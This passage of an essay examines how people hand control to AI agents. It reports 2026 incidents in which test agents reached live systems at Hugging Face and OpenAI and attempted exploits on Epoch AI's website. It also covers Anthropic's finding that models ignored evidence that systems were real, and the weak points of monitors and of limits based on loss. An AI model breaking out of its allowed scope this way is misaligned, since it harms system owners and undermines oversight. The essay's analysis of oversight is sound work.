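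OpenAI's response was the most drastic. Agents in one of its tests had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

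On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions to its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week the computing power for Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose share of the chips grew enough to offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that total computing power dropped by only about 2%. People at OpenAI could stop a particular model, but doing so did little to slow research as a whole.

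Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes tests in which a wrong setting had connected the models to the internet. The models took the systems to be simulated and ignored evidence that they were real. Anthropic judged this behavior reckless and found no attempt to hide it.

In the middle of those weeks, the company made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The two decisions are consistent if the tests of the classifier are right, because a human who approves nearly everything would not have prevented much. Developers responded by taking back control over where agents run and what they can reach, and by putting more software in charge of watching them, but they did not go back to approving each action.

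The lessons also spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October, when agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during an evaluation by an outside testing company.

Taking control back also requires people who can do the work. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. The change makes sense, and the experts are still at the company. But if OpenAI had to switch its agents off for a few months, its researchers would have less help than they had before the agents took over.

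Some companies are discussing limits to set before the next failure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company adopt common limits and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. The limits would use several measurements, including pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

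Such a limit would resemble the exchange's automatic pause, except that an exchange can force every trader to stop, while each AI company would measure itself and decide whether to comply. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so a model could get much better at AI research without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

### Why goals stay with people for longer

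The answers to the four questions differ a good deal between these cases:

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who approves | Who can reverse it | How good the human check is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research at AI companies | People | People approve results; software checks actions | The company can pause training or agents | Unknown without the monitors' miss rate |
| Claude Code | Mostly the user | The user approves plans; software checks most actions | The user, for most changes to code | Active for plans, poor for single actions |
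| Personal agents | The user, and sometimes the agent | Varies with the user's settings | Often possible for purchases, not for sent email | Little evidence |
| Breast screening | The health service | A radiologist | Clinics, while they have enough readers | A trial measured the combined result |
| Share trading | Investment firms | Nobody, for single trades | Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades | Too slow during a crash; useful before and after |

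In each of these areas, people handed over execution first. Where there were too many steps to read, they next handed over approval of individual steps. People have mostly kept the power to set goals and limits and to stop the systems, and in trading they have done so for well over a decade.

The effort that review takes explains much of this order. A project may involve one plan and a thousand commands, so checking the plan takes little effort and can prevent the largest mistakes. The order could change if agents start proposing hundreds of plans a day, because approving plans would then become as tedious as approving commands is now. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which suggests that the number of decisions at AI companies is rising quickly.

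Someone who sets the goals can also lose effective control if an AI writes the options they choose from. A Claude Code user who rejects 39% of plans is still choosing among plans Claude drafted from information Claude gathered. If the rejection rate falls to 10% next year, the plans may have improved, or users may have stopped reading them. Anthropic could find out which by inserting a few bad plans among the real ones, as it did with dangerous commands.
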